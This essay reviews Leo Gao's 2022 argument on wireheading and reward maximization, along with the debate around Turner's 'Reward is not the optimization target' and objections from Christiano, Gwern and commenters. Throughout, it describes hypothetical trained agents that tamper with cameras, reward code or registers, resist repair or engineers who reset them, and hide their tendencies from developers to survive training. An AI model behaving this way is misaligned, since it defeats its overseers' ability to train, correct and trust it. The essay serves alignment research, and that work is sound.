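# Leo Gao on wireheading, reward tampering and reward maximization

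## What was believed about reward-seeking agents before September 2022

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training procedure makes well-scored behavior more likely. Chess and Go programs have learned to play this way, and developers now use the method on language models. An old worry is that a capable enough system would pursue the reward itself, for instance by breaking into the computer that calculates it, and neglect the task its designers wanted done. This is usually called wireheading. In September 2022 the AI researcher Leo Gao published a short post, "Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization". It responded to *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from that July in which Alex Turner attributed most of the worry to a mistake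 about what reward does to a system in training.

### The training loop

Suppose a robot is learning to put trash in a bin. Its camera captures an image of a bottle on the floor. The *policy*, which in modern systems is a trained neural network, takes this image (the state) as input and assigns a probability to each possible next action, for example 0.5 to rolling forward, 0.3 to closing the gripper and 0.2 to turning left. The robot samples an action from these probabilities and carries it out. Some steps later, the bottle lands in the bin. The *reward function*, a program that takes observations and returns a number, detects the new piece of trash in the bin and returns 1. The computer stores that 1 at a physical memory location, the *reward register*. The *RL algorithm*, such as PPO or Q-learning, then reads the register and changes the policy so that the actions leading up to the 1 become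 more probable in similar situations. The process repeats with the next image.

For the simplest policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, the change to the network follows this formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $J$ for the expected total reward, and $\tau$ for one complete run through states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, with total reward $R(\tau)$. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in which to move the weights to make an action more probable, and the reward sets how far they move. In the formula, the reward therefore multiplies the update and is not an input to the policy. The average covers only runs that the current policy produces, and much of Turner's case depends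 on that.

Gao uses *RL agent* to mean a policy together with the RL algorithm that keeps updating it. If the engineers switch off the algorithm and ship the robot, only the policy remains, and nothing reads the register any more.

Textbooks usually place the reward function outside the world the agent acts on. In the *embedded setting*, the sensors, the reward function and the RL algorithm are all parts of that world, and the agent's actions can affect them. A real cleaning robot, for example, shares a room with its own camera, wiring and computer. It could get reward without cleaning by tipping the bin over and throwing the same bottle away again. This is *specification gaming*, because the reward function runs exactly as written and the fault lies in what the designers wrote. The robot could also tape a photograph of a full bin over its camera, rewrite the reward program, or put a large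 number straight into the register that stores the reward. These are all forms of *tampering*, which means interfering with the inputs, code or output of the process that computes reward.

### Agents that plan for reward

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) traces the word "wireheading" to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward center of its brain. Writers on AI adopted the word for more or less any tampering. Gao gave it a narrower sense later in 2022.

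In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out what a machine would do in the rat's position. Their RL agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run AIXI. Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The box runs any program the agent chooses, so the agent can replace whatever it would have observed. Reward, a number between 0 and 1, is part of the observation, so the agent can set the box to show a constant reward of 1.

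The agent uses the box if it is confident enough that such a box exists. Let $P$ be its probability that one exists, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would earn full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds when $\bar r$ is 0.5, and about 0.91 when $\bar r$ is 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be that confident.

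They ran the same analysis on agents that don't maximize reward. An agent built to reach a goal feeds itself the observations that count as success, and one built to predict its inputs makes them predictable. Only an agent built to gain knowledge mostly avoids using the box, since it learns nothing about the world from inputs it has programmed itself. They then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified version of this case, the best RL agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and only a change to its code can lower it. Such a wireheading agent would have a reason to resist repair. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so escape its users' training.

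By 2019 the topic had a standard division. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) separate tampering from specification gaming (which they call "reward gaming") and sort tampering by whether the agent alters the reward function, its inputs, or the human feedback that trains it. Feedback becomes a target when designers try to fix gaming by letting people correct the reward function while the agent is running, because the agent can then stop people from giving corrections or manipulate them into giving the wrong ones.

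Everitt and Hutter also define precisely when an agent has a motive to tamper, using a diagram whose arrows show cause and effect. An agent has a tampering incentive toward some item if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through the item, to its reward, and the item affects the reward by some route other than informing the agent's later choices. In their example, an agent pushes objects around a grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. One chain runs from the agent's pushes through the position of a diamond to future reward. If the agent can also reach the code that counts diamonds, another chain runs through the code. For an agent that picks whatever plan has the largest total future reward, these are two ways of raising the same number, and editing the code may well raise it more.

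The proposed solutions changed what the agent maximizes. Hibbard's agents have a *utility function* in roughly the sense Gao would later use. It assigns numbers to descriptions of the whole world, whereas a reward function takes only observations as input. Such an agent gains nothing by taping over the camera, because its model of the world still contains a dirty floor. Hibbard gives the same reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. The addict would no longer value health or family, and someone who values them now considers that a bad outcome. Everitt and Hutter likewise describe agents that judge the future by their present reward function and so gain nothing by rewriting it.

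All of this concerns agents that maximize reward by definition. Everitt and Hutter study incentives as a guide to behavior in the limit of growing capability, and acknowledge that in practice behavior also depends on the training algorithm, the data and even the random seed.

### Turner's essay

Turner denied that training on reward generally produces such an agent. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The trash robot would qualify if it preferred a dirty floor with the reward button pressed to a clean floor without the press. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

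Turner's argument originally began with the claim that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, though he later withdrew this as a general statement about policy gradients. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it bins some trash. Just before each press, the robot's network was recognizing trash and steering the gripper, so the update strengthens those computations. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting that the robot enjoys it. If the robot learns that the button causes updates, it can work out that a press would make it more likely to press again. But its training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of updates, so this knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button.

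Turner describes a route to wireheading. If the network was already computing something like "this will bring reward" when it acted, the update strengthens that computation too. But Turner asks why anyone should expect such thoughts early in training. Nobody worries that a robot trained in a blue room will come to act on the thought that putting trash away leads to blue walls, though that could equally well happen.

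RL theorems guarantee that some algorithms will reach the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions that real agents don't meet. One such algorithm, value iteration, estimates the value of every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to its neighbors. After enough passes, a huge reward anywhere in the world affects the agent's current choice. Turner comments that an algorithm with this guarantee could turn anyone into a drug addict, by sending them across the world to the most rewarding drug. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a real agent explores selectively, and if it never tries wireheading, no update ever pushes it toward wireheading.

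An agent that already cares about clean floors also has a reason to keep away from the button, because pressing it would turn the agent into one that stops cleaning. Hibbard reasoned the same way about the addict, except that his agents have their values by design, while Turner's robot picked them up in training. In the essay's footnotes, Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that such an agent would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from using it to change its values. Pope classes this as power-seeking, but designers would still see a robot interfering with its reward machinery.

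Turner then addresses the argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it keeps whatever gets high reward. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of an organism's genes, but it produced humans, who mostly don't care about spreading their genes. So selecting for X doesn't always yield something that pursues X. This example doesn't show how often that happens, so Turner adds a more direct argument. Selecting for reward selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward in training. If the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favors agents that seek reward, the goal, or red things.

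Turner concludes that wireheading was "never a high-probability problem" for RL-trained agents, unless someone supplies a specific story of how thoughts about getting reward would come to drive the agent's main decisions. AIXI is an exception because it maximizes reward by construction, but Turner sees no reason to think that trained systems approach AIXI in the limit. Turner does expect intelligent agents to care about reward a little, as some people do, and allows that training an agent on tasks as varied as mazes and sonnets might strengthen its thoughts about reward, since reward is the one thing the tasks share. The essay does not analyze language models that are pretrained on text before RL begins.

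### Christiano's objection

The main objection came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the comments. He wrote that a system with a sophisticated understanding of its situation will tend to perform better by choosing actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to do the task. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights, should therefore favor the first policy over time. Christiano considered the higher score itself a strong reason to expect that policy, and thought Turner had only pointed out that the process might fall short of the optimum in some way. He also asked why GPT-3, which presumably began with crude statistics about words, ever came to represent their meanings if training can only strengthen what a network already does. Finally, he thought the human analogy was weak because human brains have a lot going on besides learning from reward.

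In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra puts a similar burden of proof on optimists. She argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to "play the training game" (do whatever scores best) is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. Cotra would want to see researchers correctly predict such shortfalls many times before being reassured by a prediction of this kind.

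Turner answered that an RL agent helps to choose its own training data. For example, an agent that has learned to like raspberries, worth 1 reward each, might face a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it can stay out of the maze, and the RL algorithm never gets the experience that would change it. Turner also disputed that a higher score is a mechanism, since it may be a reason why an outcome should happen but does not trace the causal steps. On the GPT-3 comparison, Turner replied that an update most naturally builds on the parts of the world the network was modeling when it acted. A maze-runner has to tell exits from walls, so it will develop features for them, but it doesn't need to represent a register in some computer, even one whose contents correlate perfectly with the updates.

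Another commenter thought the blueberry story was inconsistent, because an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the reward, and a planning agent would go and get it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who models the brain as an RL system, defended a weaker claim, that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. He argued that after a few early successes an agent might come to want the task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to say in advance which. If it wants the task and understands its situation, it may then avoid cases in which the reward doesn't match the task.

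The strength of this defense depends on how often the task and the reward favor different actions in training. Turner's argument is good if they differ only over a button that the robot has never touched. Christiano argued that they differ nearly everywhere unless designers take extraordinary care over the reward. An AI trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like, and it can discover this without unusual exploration. In that case, the exploration argument gives little protection, and Turner's case rests on the claim about which features a network builds first.

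### Whether the point was new

Other commenters accepted the point about reward and said they had already made it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three objectives. The first is the one that training uses to select a system, which in RL is generally the expected total reward. The *mesa-objective* is the one that the trained policy itself pursues, if it pursues any. The *behavioral objective* is the one that the policy appears to optimize, judged by its behavior. A policy can appear to optimize something without pursuing it, just as a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without pursuing anything. Once training is over, a policy's actions depend only on its own workings and no longer on the reward.

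"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a maze in which every door during training is red and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. A policy that seeks doors and a policy that seeks red things score the same in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first would go to the doors and the second to the red objects. The example is very close to Turner's red goal, which came three years later. The paper also uses the evolution analogy, but warns that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny.

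One of the paper's authors wrote under Turner's essay that its basic conceptual point was "entirely contained" in the paper. Turner replied that this covered only half of the essay. The other half was that a reward function is a different type of thing from a utility function, and Hubinger and colleagues had blurred the distinction by calling reward an "objective" throughout. The co-author saw this as only a choice of words. If both sides agree that reward affects behavior solely by reinforcing what the network already computes, then whether they call it an objective changes no prediction. That seems right about the mechanism. Turner could fairly point out, though, that some readers of the paper still expected reward maximizers, and the co-author had met such readers too. Turner later reread a related piece, "Utility ≠ Reward", and conceded that at least some people had understood the point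 before.

The same co-author had for some time been telling people not to expect RL agents to wirehead in the generic case, unless the option to wirehead is present in the training environment. Another commenter blamed part of the dispute on Turner's title, which implies that there is only one optimization target, when the RL algorithm has one and the policy may have another. This commenter advised against asking what the "RL agent" optimizes, because the phrase can mean either the algorithm or the policy.

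## Gao's argument of September 2022

Gao published his post on 21 September 2022, two months after Turner's essay. It belongs to a sequence called *Alignment Stream of Thought*, which Gao used for ideas that were still "rough and in-progress". He warned that he was more likely than usual to disown these ideas later. He covers several steps of the argument in only a sentence or two and leaves some of the reasoning unstated.

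Gao, who had discussed the ideas with Turner, accepts the headline of *Reward is not the optimization target*: RL does not by default produce policies whose goal is reward. He rejects some of what Turner concluded from it, especially about wireheading. He also disagrees with Turner's picture of an RL agent as something that carries out whatever behaviors past reward has strengthened. The post makes three main claims:

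- An RL policy cannot care about "reward" at all in an embedded setting. (Turner had only called this unlikely.)
- RL agents can wirehead all the same, and under some circumstances they probably will.
- Humans fit the same description, so nobody needs a special mechanism to explain why people care about things in the world.

"Wireheading" has its broad sense here and covers any tampering.

Under Gao's definitions, an agent can wirehead even if no policy can care about reward. The RL agent, meaning the policy and the algorithm together, optimizes expected reward, while the policy's own behavioral objective may be something else. A robot can therefore end up tampering because the algorithm found a policy that tampers, whatever that policy's objective is.

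### From selection to tampering

Gao's argument starts from the set of all policies that a network could implement with different weights. Each policy earns some average reward, and the RL algorithm searches the set for policies that would have earned a high one. Gao leaves open whether it searches in small steps from the current policy, as PPO does, or more widely. Either way, the algorithm selects policies for the reward they earn, and a policy can earn high reward without caring about reward.

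In the embedded setting, some of these policies tamper with the reward machinery, and Gao observes that the highest-scoring policies are among them. He concludes that "sufficiently powerful RL algorithms (not policies!)" should tend to choose tampering policies. The parenthesis separates the power of the algorithm from the intelligence of the policy. A very intelligent robot trained by a weak algorithm may never tamper, because it uses its intelligence for whatever it already wants. But an extremely powerful algorithm might find a sequence of arm movements that happened to set the register, and then even a robot that understood nothing would tamper.

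There are many such policies, with different aims. Gao lists one that changes the world as the designers intended, one that alters the reward function so that it returns higher values, one that changes the number in the register, and one that makes a particular transistor in the processor misfire. In his terms, each optimizes a utility function because each aims at some state of the world, which includes the contents of a register as well as the state of the floor.

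### Four robots with the same score

Suppose there are ten pieces of trash on the floor and the reward function returns 1 for each piece that the camera records going into the bin. The register holds a signed 32-bit integer, so the largest number it can store is $2^{31}-1$, or 2,147,483,647. Four robots have each learned a different goal.

| What the policy wants | What it does if it can tamper | Reward if it can tamper | Reward if it cannot |
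|---|---|---|---|
| Trash in the bin | Bins ten items | 10 | 10 |
| A camera view of ten items going into the bin | Plays a recording to the camera | 10 | 10 |
| A high output from the reward code | Changes the 1 to 100, then bins ten items | 1,000 | 10 |
| A large number in the register | Writes in the largest number that fits | 2,147,483,647 | 10 |

If tampering is possible during training, the last robot earns far more reward than the others. If the engineers instead lock the computer away and guard the camera, binning the trash is the only way to get a large number into the register, and the only way to get the desired camera view or code output. All four robots then bin ten items and score 10. They differ only in their mesa-objectives, not in their behavior, so the reward gives the algorithm no basis for preferring one to another. More training in the same sealed room wouldn't help,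 because the robots would score the same on every run.

The four robots start to behave differently when someone ships them to a house where they can reach their own electronics. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post from May 2026, makes the general point that identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

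Turner's red goal and the red doors of Hubinger and colleagues already showed that training can fail to separate two goals. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs will fake good behavior in training to gain power, has a similar example with gold coins. Gao's list extends the point to the reward machinery. Each stage between the floor and the weight update also correlates with reward in training, so a policy could have learned any of them as a goal.

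Gao also mentions a policy that cares about a register with no connection to the RL algorithm, and says that the algorithm does not select for such a policy. This holds only if tampering can happen in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes a similar case, an AI that wants a high reward number in its log files. If this AI edits the logs but not the reward used for training, training does not reinforce the edit. But if its best option is to pass the test cases, which raises both the logged number and the training reward, training will reinforce it. In the sealed room, a robot that wanted a large number in the log would also score 10.

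Engineers could try to break the tie by letting the robots tamper in training and then punishing them. Suppose they catch the fourth robot overwriting the register and replace its number with 0 before the algorithm reads it. This counts against wanting a large number in the register, but not against wanting a large number at the moment the algorithm reads it, because the robot didn't get one. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a related result for an idealized agent that has to infer its goal from what it observes. When such an agent receives a large reward, it may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute this. Their agent reasons about its goal, whereas Gao's policies have the goals that training gave them. In both cases, the hypothesis that the final signal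 is the goal fits every possible set of rewards, while "trash in the bin" fits only if the engineers never make a mistake.

### Whether any reward is left to want

Gao's most surprising claim is that none of these policies cares, or could care, about reward. In a textbook, reward reaches the agent from outside the world through its own channel, so wanting reward could mean wanting a high number in that channel. A real robot has only a series of physical events, running from the camera to the change in the weights, and no separate channel for reward. A policy could aim at any of these events, but Gao sees nothing beyond them called "reward" that it could aim at.

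The tampering strategies all help to make the algorithm choose the present policy as the next one, so perhaps a reward-seeking policy is one whose goal is to be chosen. Gao replies that this is again a preference about the world, and that it hardly describes a reward maximizer, because it bypasses the concept of reward altogether. A robot with this goal could, for instance, copy its own weights over its successor's and collect no reward.

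The behavioral selection model separates the two goals in the same way and describes a test to distinguish them. Developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the tendency out of it. An "influence-seeker", which wants its own tendencies to survive into deployment, would decline so that the developers don't detect it. So Gao was right that wanting to be chosen is a different goal from wanting reward, but the test also assumes that reward-seekers are possible.

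Gao claims that any preference a policy has over "reward" can be mapped onto a preference over facts of the world. That seems correct, but it doesn't make the preference disappear. Similarly, money is paper in one place and an entry in a bank's database in another, with no further substance behind these, yet people can still be greedy for it. The mapping is also very easy to carry out. The behavioral selection model notes in its footnotes that any agent can be described as maximizing a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what the agent does and 0 to everything else. If every possible behavior can be described as a preference about the world, then being able to describe reward-seeking this way is no evidence against it.

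Turner's definition of a reward optimizer also remains usable, since it concerns choices and doesn't require the policy to represent reward. The fourth robot is a reward optimizer by this definition, because it would leave the floor dirty if it could write a large number into the register, and would do little to clean the floor if that left the register at zero. Gao came close to saying so later that year, when he wrote in *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (2022) that interfering directly with the reward signal is about as close as an embedded policy can get to maximizing reward.

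The argument therefore shows that reward-seeking has to be restated as a goal about the world. It rules out reward-seeking only in the sense of wanting a number that exists outside the world. The restatement is useful because the prediction that an AI will seek reward is incomplete until someone says which physical event it will seek. A counterfeiter and a bank hacker both want money, but the police need different methods to catch them. Likewise, the robot that wants a certain camera view would be satisfied with a recording and might not mind if an engineer reset the register, while the robot that wants a large number in the register would have a reason to stop the engineer. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes among models that try to manipulate sensor readings, human evaluations or numbers in a database, and calls for experiments on how such models generalize.

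### From highest-scoring to likely

The other doubtful step is from "the highest-scoring policies tamper" to "powerful algorithms will tend to choose policies that tamper". If a powerful algorithm means one that finds the highest-scoring policy, the conclusion follows almost by definition. If it means PPO with a larger computer, the conclusion needs further argument, because PPO learns only from runs that the current policy produces.

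Let $p$ be the probability that the robot tampers in any one run, and suppose it stays fixed until the first success. The probability that at least one of $N$ runs contains tampering is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

With a million runs and $p = 10^{-9}$, the chance of seeing any tampering is about one in a thousand. The algorithm will very probably never come across the policy worth two billion, so the size of that reward makes no difference. With $p = 10^{-5}$, it should see tampering about ten times. In the simplest policy gradient method, each of those runs counts about 215 million times as much as a run in which the robot bins ten items. Practical algorithms rescale rewards and limit the size of each step, so the network would change less violently, but in the same direction. A change in $p$ can therefore take tampering from almost impossible to almost certain without changing which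 policy scores highest.

The highest-scoring policies needn't all tamper, either. Suppose the engineers program the algorithm to treat any total above 10 as 10. A robot that always bins all ten items then ties with one that overwrites the register. In practice, a robot that doesn't tamper would occasionally drop something and average perhaps 9.6, so tampering would keep an advantage of 0.4, a much weaker incentive than an advantage of two billion. In an embedded setting, the robot might also be able to remove the cap.

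Gao ends this part of the post by saying that whether an RL agent wireheads depends on how powerful the RL algorithm is, how easy it is for a policy to wirehead, and the algorithm's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to arrive at some policies before others that score equally well. Depending on these, training might produce a policy that cares about the right parts of the world or one that cares about the register. His case therefore doesn't rest on which policy scores highest, and this claim is weaker than the earlier step and much easier to defend. It is also compatible with Turner's point about exploration, since if a robot never tries to tamper, either tampering is hard to find or the algorithm is weak.

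Later theoretical work has mostly taken this weaker form. The behavioral selection model likens training to Bayesian inference, where a motivation's score in training acts as the evidence and everything else that affects its likelihood acts as the prior, so a forecaster should combine the two rather than simply name the highest-scoring motivation. The post describing the model says that many current models probably finish RL without ever trying some of the cheats that training would reward, and that a model caught and penalized for a crude cheat early on may never try the subtle version that would have been rewarded. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* likewise finds that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on which strategies it explores first.

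Inductive biases matter most in the sealed room, where all four robots score 10 and reward can't distinguish between them. Simplicity is the bias usually proposed, but a rough calculation by Carlsmith, made for the question of power-seeking AIs, suggests it may have very little effect. Suppose a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about $10^{15}$. Fifty bits are enough to label any of them, so making an average concept into a goal should take at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. By this estimate, a robot that already understands both floors and registers could come to have either as its goal with almost no extra parameters.

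A robot that wants a large number in the register must work out that binning trash will raise it, a step that a robot that wants trash in the bin can skip. Carlsmith supposes that this extra reasoning takes ten steps in a network with fewer than 10,000 steps per input, or around 0.1% of the computation. He expects this to matter more than the difference in simplicity between the two goals. It would count slightly against the register as the robot's goal, though Carlsmith warns that this is a toy calculation.

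Varied training could have the opposite effect, as Turner had allowed. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives a toy mathematical model of this possibility, comparing reasoning about reward with behaviors that score well without it. In this model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of that initial improbability. Gao's three factors would need a relationship of this kind before anyone could use them to make predictions, but so far this one describes only a toy model, and it concerns reward-seeking thoughts rather than tampering as such.

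### People as RL agents

Gao's third claim applies the same description to people. The brain's reward circuitry corresponds to the RL algorithm, and the rest of the brain to the policy. When people say "I", they mean the policy, so what they want is what the policy wants, such as friends, a good meal or a finished piece of work.

This explains why most people would refuse electrodes in their reward centers. They know that the current would produce more reward than anything else in their lives, but this knowledge is in the policy, which doesn't particularly seek reward. The reward circuitry is simpler and can't reinforce an experience the person has never had. Gao expects that if a surgeon implanted the electrodes anyway, the circuitry would rewire the rest of the brain to want to keep them. People can also get around this circuitry by keeping rewards out of reach, for example by not having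 cigarettes in the house.

In addiction, the reward circuitry prevails over the rest of the brain. A person tries a drug without foreseeing the consequences, and the circuitry then changes what they want. Gao therefore argues that the same factors determine whether humans and RL agents wirehead, and that a theory of human values needs no ingredient unique to humans.

Much of this agrees with Turner, who also thought that people refuse to wirehead because it threatens what they already care about. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can model the effects of pressing it, and compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib. In Gao's terms, the designers should wait until the policy can outsmart the algorithm. Gao adds that a policy clever enough to resist one algorithm might still lose to a stronger one.

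The analogy shows that an agent can know exactly how to get more reward and still not want to, but it is less reassuring about machines. A person learns from a single life and has a good deal of control over what happens in it, whereas a robot in training may go through a million runs in rooms that engineers chose and it can't refuse to enter. If the robot has a one in 100,000 chance per run of finding the equivalent of the drug, it will find it about ten times in a million runs.

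## The replies, and Gao's four terms

Gao's post drew seven comments, most of them friendly. The longest exchange was about whether the highest-scoring policies are also the likely ones. A commenter agreed that an RL algorithm will reinforce any policy that exploits a short cut between its actions and the source of reward, but only if the policy takes the short cut during training. The algorithm gets no feedback on actions the robot didn't take. The commenter compared this to computing gradients for a program that branches. If the program takes the first branch, the gradients describe only how that branch contributed to the output.

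The commenter therefore thought that arguments about which policies score highest are weak. Every update depends on the current policy, and the commenter expected this to hold however strong the algorithm is, especially when the policy is clever in the way a person is. By the earlier formula, a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of tampering in each episode (one complete run) has only about a 1% chance of tampering at least once in 10,000 episodes.

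Gao replied that this still assumed a weak algorithm. PPO runs the current policy and adjusts it slightly, but an RL algorithm doesn't have to work like that. His extreme example was an algorithm that is itself a giant neural network with a powerful model of the world, and picks which policies to try to learn as much as possible from each trial. His milder example was a human reward system that could plan ahead a little and subtly steer people toward things they hadn't yet realized were addictive.

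A similar algorithm might steer the trash robot toward the shelf where its own computer sits. If this raised the chance of tampering to one in 10,000 per episode, there would be about a 63% chance of tampering at least once in the same 10,000 episodes. An algorithm that could predict the effect of overwriting the register could try it in the first episode, without relying on chance.

Gao also suggested that inductive biases might favor tampering, if the simplest policy is one that targets memory registers. The commenter was very skeptical of simplicity arguments about neural networks, particularly in RL, and asked what in the original objection depended on a weak algorithm. Gao didn't reply, but his examples already provided an answer, since an algorithm that chooses its own experiments is not limited to what the current policy happens to do. The commenter's objection still applies to PPO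 and similar algorithms.

### Turner's question about the disconnected register

Turner wrote down a reaction to each of Gao's main claims before reading the argument, and was unsure only about the claim that RL agents may well wirehead. By the end of the post, Turner agreed with all the claims. Gao had presented the post partly as a response to shard theory, the account of how reinforcement forms values that Turner was developing with Quintin Pope. Turner replied that shard theory doesn't need a special human algorithm either, and that Gao's section on people followed the same reasoning that had led Turner and Pope to the theory.

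Gao had written that the RL algorithm does not select for a policy that cares about a register not connected to the algorithm. Turner still asked why not, since selection happens only while the algorithm is running. If two robots both overwrite the reward register and one then cuts the cable between the register and the algorithm, both have earned the same reward up to the cut. The algorithm therefore has no basis for preferring the robot that leaves the cable alone.

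This depends on when the robot cuts the cable. If it does so before the algorithm reads the number, no update follows and nothing reinforces the tampering. If it does so afterwards, the update has already happened and no later training can reverse it. Gao seems to have had in mind a register that was never connected, and overwriting it would bring no reward. So he and Turner can both be right, though Turner's case is more troubling for the engineers, because their robot ends its own training just after the tampering has been reinforced.

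Another commenter doubted that even a very powerful optimizer would find the tampering policies. An optimizer that is part of the world has to model itself to work out which policy is best, and that model has to include the modeling. The commenter suggested that the problem might therefore have no computable solution, except in special cases, and that Gao needed to rule this out. This would be a problem for an algorithm that had to deduce the single best policy, but PPO only runs policies and adds up their reward. A robot that overwrites its register will outscore one that doesn't, even if nobody can work out whether some other policy would score higher.

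### Two kinds of planner

In RL, a *model-based* method predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan, while a *model-free* method learns what to do from past reward without such planning. One comment under Gao's post warned that his argument can fail for model-based methods if the designers define the reward in terms of the agent's model of the world. If training had given such an agent the right goal, it would pursue whatever the reward function specifies and have no incentive to tamper with it.

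For example, suppose a robot's world model correctly predicts the results of two plans. If the robot cleans, ten pieces of trash end up in the bin and the register reads 10. If it overwrites the register, no trash ends up in the bin and the register reads 2,147,483,647. A planner that ranks plans by the predicted number in the register will overwrite it, while one that ranks them by the predicted amount of trash in the bin will clean. Both planners use the same world model and plan equally well, so knowing that a robot is "model-based" isn't enough to tell whether it will tamper. The second planner follows the same principle as Hibbard's agents.

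The question came up again two months later under Gao's follow-up post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*. One commenter argued that model-based AI solves every form of tampering, because a robot that judges plans by whether they leave trash around will predict that destroying its camera leads to less cleaning. Another replied that this depends on what the robot's value function (its learned estimate of how good a situation is) rates highly. The second commenter expected a value function built from GPT-3 to give a high rating to a plan such as typing a command that will make you feel amazingly good. An agent could also tamper to protect its present values from further updates, which was Pope's point about the reward button.

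The first commenter then restated the proposal that designers should make value depend on variables in the agent's world model instead of training value to approximate the sum of future rewards. This would remove the motive to tamper if the designers could find the variable that stands for trash on the floor and connect the agent's values to it. If they rely on reward to make the connection, they face the same ambiguity as in the sealed room.

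### Gwern's objection

Turner had written in *Reward is not the optimization target* that its main lessons probably held for model-based methods too, while allowing that some RL algorithm might produce agents that come close to optimizing reward. On 18 September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", which includes PPO and the simpler REINFORCE.

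Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, considered this a fatal concession because it restricts the essay to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. Humans plan, and language models have learned from human text to imitate agents that plan, so both are model-based. Gwern concluded that both optimize reward if they are smart and knowledgeable enough, and complained that readers came away from the essay believing the opposite.

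Gwern also argued that the essay's claim fails even within the model-free setting. Suppose a simple network that receives no input repeatedly chooses between two levers. The left lever usually gives a reward of 1 and the right usually gives 0, so the network learns to pull the left one when trained with REINFORCE. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one. It has learned an action that used to be rewarded, and reward is not its target.

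Now suppose REINFORCE trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, and the network receives its past rewards as input. The levers swap places from time to time during training. After training ends and the weights are frozen, someone swaps the levers again. The network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and then switches. It has learned to infer from its recent rewards which lever gives a reward.

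The number five can come from Bayes' rule. If the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, each failure is four times as likely after a swap as without one. Five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by $4^5 = 1{,}024$, just enough to outweigh a prior probability of one in a thousand. REINFORCE doesn't do this calculation, but it can train a network that does something equivalent. Gwern compared this to evolution, which cannot plan but produced people who can plan how to win a game of Go. Gwern used evolution to show that a learning process with no goal can produce an agent that has one, whereas Turner had used it to show that selecting for something needn't produce an agent that pursues it.

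The lever example refutes any claim that a model-free algorithm can't produce a reward optimizer, but it doesn't show whether the recurrent network would wirehead. The network responds to the reward history in its input, which is only a copy of the number that the algorithm uses. If someone fed it a false history after training, it would presumably choose whichever lever that history favored. In Gao's terms, its target is a particular physical event, the arrival of 1s at its input.

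Gwern's broader claim about people and language models goes further than this example supports. Gwern also wrote that a model-based algorithm may learn something that doesn't optimize reward, and that there is no hard and fast distinction between the two kinds of method. If so, showing that language models are model-based doesn't establish that reward is their target.

People are a difficult case for Gwern as well. One commenter answered that they were human and would still refuse to leave their family for an "experience machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its user a lifetime of ideal but simulated experiences. Another commenter, who had studied dopamine as a neuroscientist, thought that people do optimize reward, but badly. In their view, people who imagine entering the machine picture the suffering of those they would leave behind so vividly that it outweighs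 all the pleasures they would gain. This commenter expected smarter agents to add up their future rewards more accurately and so pursue reward more consistently. This explanation of the refusal may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, since refusing the machine now counts as a miscalculation.

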